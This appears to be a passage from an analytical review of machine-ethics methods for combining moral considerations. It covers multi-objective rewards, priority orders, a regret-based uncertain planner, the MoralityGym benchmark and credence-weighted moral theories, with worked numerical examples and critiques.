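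In the original story, the calculator reached its answer without recording that "Madrid" was a lie. Recording the lie would settle the choice only if an honest evasion and a lie had equal results, or if someone thinks honesty can outweigh a difference in results. As Icard and colleagues acknowledge, the program doesn't represent an intention to deceive. It counts any assertion the speaker doesn't believe as dishonest, which would include a slip of the tongue. It also treats a speaker with no opinion about a claim as disbelieving it.

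### Lists of scores and orders of priority

Learning systems can also keep considerations separate by using lists of rewards, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend. A multi-objective method discards a plan only if another plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The care robot that had to balance comfort against safety would therefore keep the compromise plan along with the two extreme ones, and the patient could ask for the compromise.

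The list of surviving plans can become very long. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions in a row, and each gives a fixed benefit either to comfort or to safety, so there are 1,024 possible plans. If the benefits are sized so that no two plans give the same totals, every plan survives, because more comfort always means less safety. A patient can't read 1,024 plans, so the robot has to shorten the list, and any method of doing so will favour some objectives over others.

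A priority order narrows the list to one plan, or to a few that tie. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics work this way. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless that conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. Asimov later wrote a story in which bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The robot has to obey, no matter how silly the order or how great the loss, because obedience ranks above its own survival.

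Strict priority also has trouble with risk, since the smallest difference in the top item settles everything. A designer can allow some slack by treating nearly equal risks as equal. Suppose an ambulance may ignore differences in risk of up to one percentage point and then takes the fastest route:

| Route | Risk of an accident | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 30 |
| B | 0.8% | 20 |
| C | 1.6% | 10 |

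With all three routes open, C is too risky compared with A, so the ambulance takes B. If A closes, C is only 0.8 points riskier than B, so the ambulance takes C. Closing A, which the ambulance wasn't using, therefore doubles the risk of the chosen route. A weighted sum of risk and time wouldn't do this, because closing A wouldn't change the scores of B and C.

### A planner that anticipates regret

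Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that HERA and several similar programs assume the result of each action is certain. Their planner handles sequences of actions with uncertain results. It stores a "worth vector" for each plan, with one entry for each moral consideration, and the entries don't have to be numbers.

In their main example, a diabetic called Hal has lost his insulin. He can wait two hours for a delivery, with a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, or take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he takes it, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. At −10 for each death, the vectors are:

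| Plan | Expected utility | Breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −8.4 | No |
| Steal | −5 | Yes |

The planner chooses between such plans using Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines looking back from every possible outcome and asks whether the choice was a mistake given what she knew. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. The company would regret making the beauty product because it gave up the chance to save lives, but it would not blame itself for trying the research and failing, because the risk was worth taking.

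The planner turns this into a rule. An outcome is objectionable under a moral theory if another plan could have led to a better outcome and also looked better beforehand. A plan's "non-acceptability" is the probability of an objectionable outcome, summed over the theories. If waiting and stealing are Hal's only plans, waiting scores 0.84, the probability that he dies, because his death is objectionable under utilitarianism. Stealing scores 1, because every outcome of the theft is objectionable under the theory that forbids stealing. If the two theories rank equally, the planner chooses waiting. If utility ranks above the law, the legal objection no longer counts, and the planner chooses stealing.

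Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version, divided into ten-minute steps, with a delivery due in 200 minutes, a risk of arrest, and the option of leaving money for Carla. They split the utilitarian theory into two theories, one that counted only Hal's welfare and one that counted only Carla's.

| Ranking of the theories | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
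| Hal first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and a duty to compensate equal, Carla second | Steal and leave the most money | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 reflects outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But it seems to come from objections on Carla's behalf, because ranking Hal first in the second row blocks only those objections and the figure falls to zero. They also say that compensation partly makes up for the theft, but the last two runs rank Carla differently, so the fall from 0.237 to 0.147 doesn't measure the effect of compensation.

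These runs, with 286 combinations of situation and time, took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop. The planner compares every possible history of every surviving plan, so Kolker and colleagues expect the computation it needs to grow exponentially and recommend it for small problems. They also had to limit how much it may spend on moral aims, because otherwise a program managing a firm's investments might give to charity until the firm went bankrupt.

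The planner keeps its considerations separate for most of the calculation, but then picks the plan with the lowest non-acceptability, a single number. This number measures how likely an objection is but not how serious it is. Unlike an ordinary expected-utility program, the planner therefore counts an avoidable death and an avoidable bruise the same if each draws one objection.

### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether learning systems follow moral norms that the researchers ranked by priority. It has 98 scenarios in small grid worlds, most of them variations on the trolley problem. A robot earns points for reaching a goal, while the benchmark separately records which norms it violates. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1.

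They then combine the norms into one "morality metric", a weighted average in which a small improvement in one norm outweighs all the norms below it. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. To get each higher norm's weight, they add 1 to the sum of the weights below it and divide the result by β, the smallest difference that should matter. With β at 0.01, two norms have weights of 1 and 200, and a third norm above them would have 20,200.

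In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people. The robot can divert it towards three others or stop it by pushing one person onto the track. If the harm score is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five, the metric gives:

| Action | Deaths | "Don't push" ranks first | "Minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
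| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Each column orders the actions correctly for its ranking. But when the ban on pushing comes first, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002. A robot that stands by a lever and does nothing scores 0.995, and a reader would hardly guess its inaction from that score.

The researchers trained four learners and compared them with a robot that moved at random. One learner ignored morality and pursued only the task reward. Another subtracted a moral cost from the task reward. The other two tried to keep the moral cost below a limit, using methods called CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. These are some of the average scores:

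| Scenario and top priority | Task only | Cost subtracted | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch, avoid personal harm | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.467 |
| Same, with self-sacrifice possible | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.955 |
| Standard switch, minimise human harm | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.297 |
| "Switch7", a complex switch puzzle, minimise human harm | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.051 |

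The learner with the subtracted cost, which learned from a single reward, came first in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking that Rosen and colleagues report. The moral cost used the same priority weights as the metric, which gave this learner a direct route to a good score. The experiment does not show whether separate rewards are necessary, because none of the learners received the norms as separate rewards or used a true priority order. Even the two learners with a limit received the moral cost as one number.

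The random robot's 0.955 is another reason for caution. It beat a method designed for safety in that scenario, presumably because random movement seldom harms anyone in the way the top norm forbids. The results do show that a system trained only on its task can behave very badly by these standards, and that adding the moral penalty to its reward helps a great deal.

### Weighting whole theories

A designer who can't decide between moral theories could keep all of them and weight each by her credence, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Each theory t gives an action a a number t(a) for how much there is to be said for it, its "choiceworthiness". If c(t) is the credence in t, the expected choiceworthiness of the action is

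EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a),

and the agent picks the action with the highest total.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, apply the formula to a firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade. The left room holds scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot can save only the insulin or the patient. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, gives 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. A duty to rescue people in immediate danger, with a credence of 0.4, gives 0 to the left room and 3 to the right.

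Szabo and Modgil argue that the credences should depend on the situation. The robot is too small to predict how long the blockade will last, so it should put less trust in its utilitarian estimate for the left room. Under one of their methods, the credence in utilitarianism for that room falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the credence in the duty rises to 0.8. The right room keeps the original credences because the robot can easily predict what happens there.

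| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Original credences | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Adjusted credences | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

In this example, the robot goes right with or without the adjustment. Its choice depends on the 3 that the duty gives the right room. With the original credences, any value below 1.5 would make the robot go left. Yet no observation could show that a breach of duty is three times as important as a utilitarian gain, just as none could show that Karl's displeasure equals Rosa's. A theory that uses huge numbers can also dominate the decision. If a designer gives a credence of only 1 per cent to a theory that rates one option 1,000 points above another, that theory adds 10 points to the gap, far more than either theory contributed here.

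In a second example, the left room scores higher under both theories, but the robot still goes right. The left and right rooms score 1 and 0 under act utilitarianism, and 4 and 3 under a rule-based version. After adjustment, the credences in the act and rule-based theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right.

- Left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- Right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

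Szabo and Modgil defend this result by comparing it with admissions at Berkeley, where women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains the arithmetic but hardly justifies the choice. If the second theory's numbers were 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the gap between the rooms would be the same, but the left room would win by 1 to 0. The robot's decision therefore depends on where the theory puts its zero, which is usually arbitrary. Berkeley's admission rates have no arbitrary zero, because they come from counts of real people. The usual formula avoids this problem by giving each theory the same credence for every action. The left room then wins by 1 whatever the credences are.

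Whichever version the designer chooses, the robot scores each action with a single number and picks the one with the highest score, as in Jeremy, though the score can reflect duties as well as results. *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, gives each theory a limited budget of votes to spend across decisions. Theories that assign large numbers therefore have no advantage, but somebody still has to set the budgets and the voting rule.

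### Whether the combining has only moved

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that designers cannot escape such choices. They mainly dispute the idea that an AI system can avoid moral theory by combining people's preferences, as reward models do. Someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them, and which procedure combines them. In their view, combining preferences "merely relocates" the moral problem, often to where nobody can see it.

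The argument also applies to programs that store a list, because Baum and Slavkovik count priority orders as a way of combining values. Their example is a program that must decide whether to censor a news article's copy of the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. It records three facts about the picture and whether each counts for or against an option:

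| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | For | Neutral | Against |
| Allow | Against | For | For |

The stored list of points doesn't settle whether to allow the picture, because the result depends on the rule the program applies to the list. If the program counts the points in favour of each option, allowing the picture wins by two to one. If an option needs at least two points in its favour, only allowing the picture is permissible. If any point against an option vetoes it, neither option is permissible and the program needs a further rule. If the program rates each option by its most decisive fact, and treats history as decisive against censoring and the child's nakedness as decisive against allowing, the two options tie.

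A defender of separate storage can accept all of this and still argue that it matters where moral considerations are combined and who can see it happen. EthEl combines them in a sentence that a nurse can read and dispute, whereas a learned reward model combines them during training, and the raters who supplied the data may never learn that they disagreed. Baum and Slavkovik would agree with much of this argument, since they ask for systems whose assumptions are explicit and open to challenge and revision.

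Being able to see a system's weights or rules isn't enough. MoralityGym's weights are public, yet two deaths barely show in its score. A nurse who can read EthEl's rule also needs someone with the authority to change it.

Storing moral considerations separately also lets different people decide how to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik describe someone who considers nudity wrong and wants her phone to block nude pictures. If a program stores the facts about the photograph separately, her phone can block it for nudity alone, while a newspaper's archive can give more weight to its historical importance. If the program stores only a total, both must accept its designer's trade-off.
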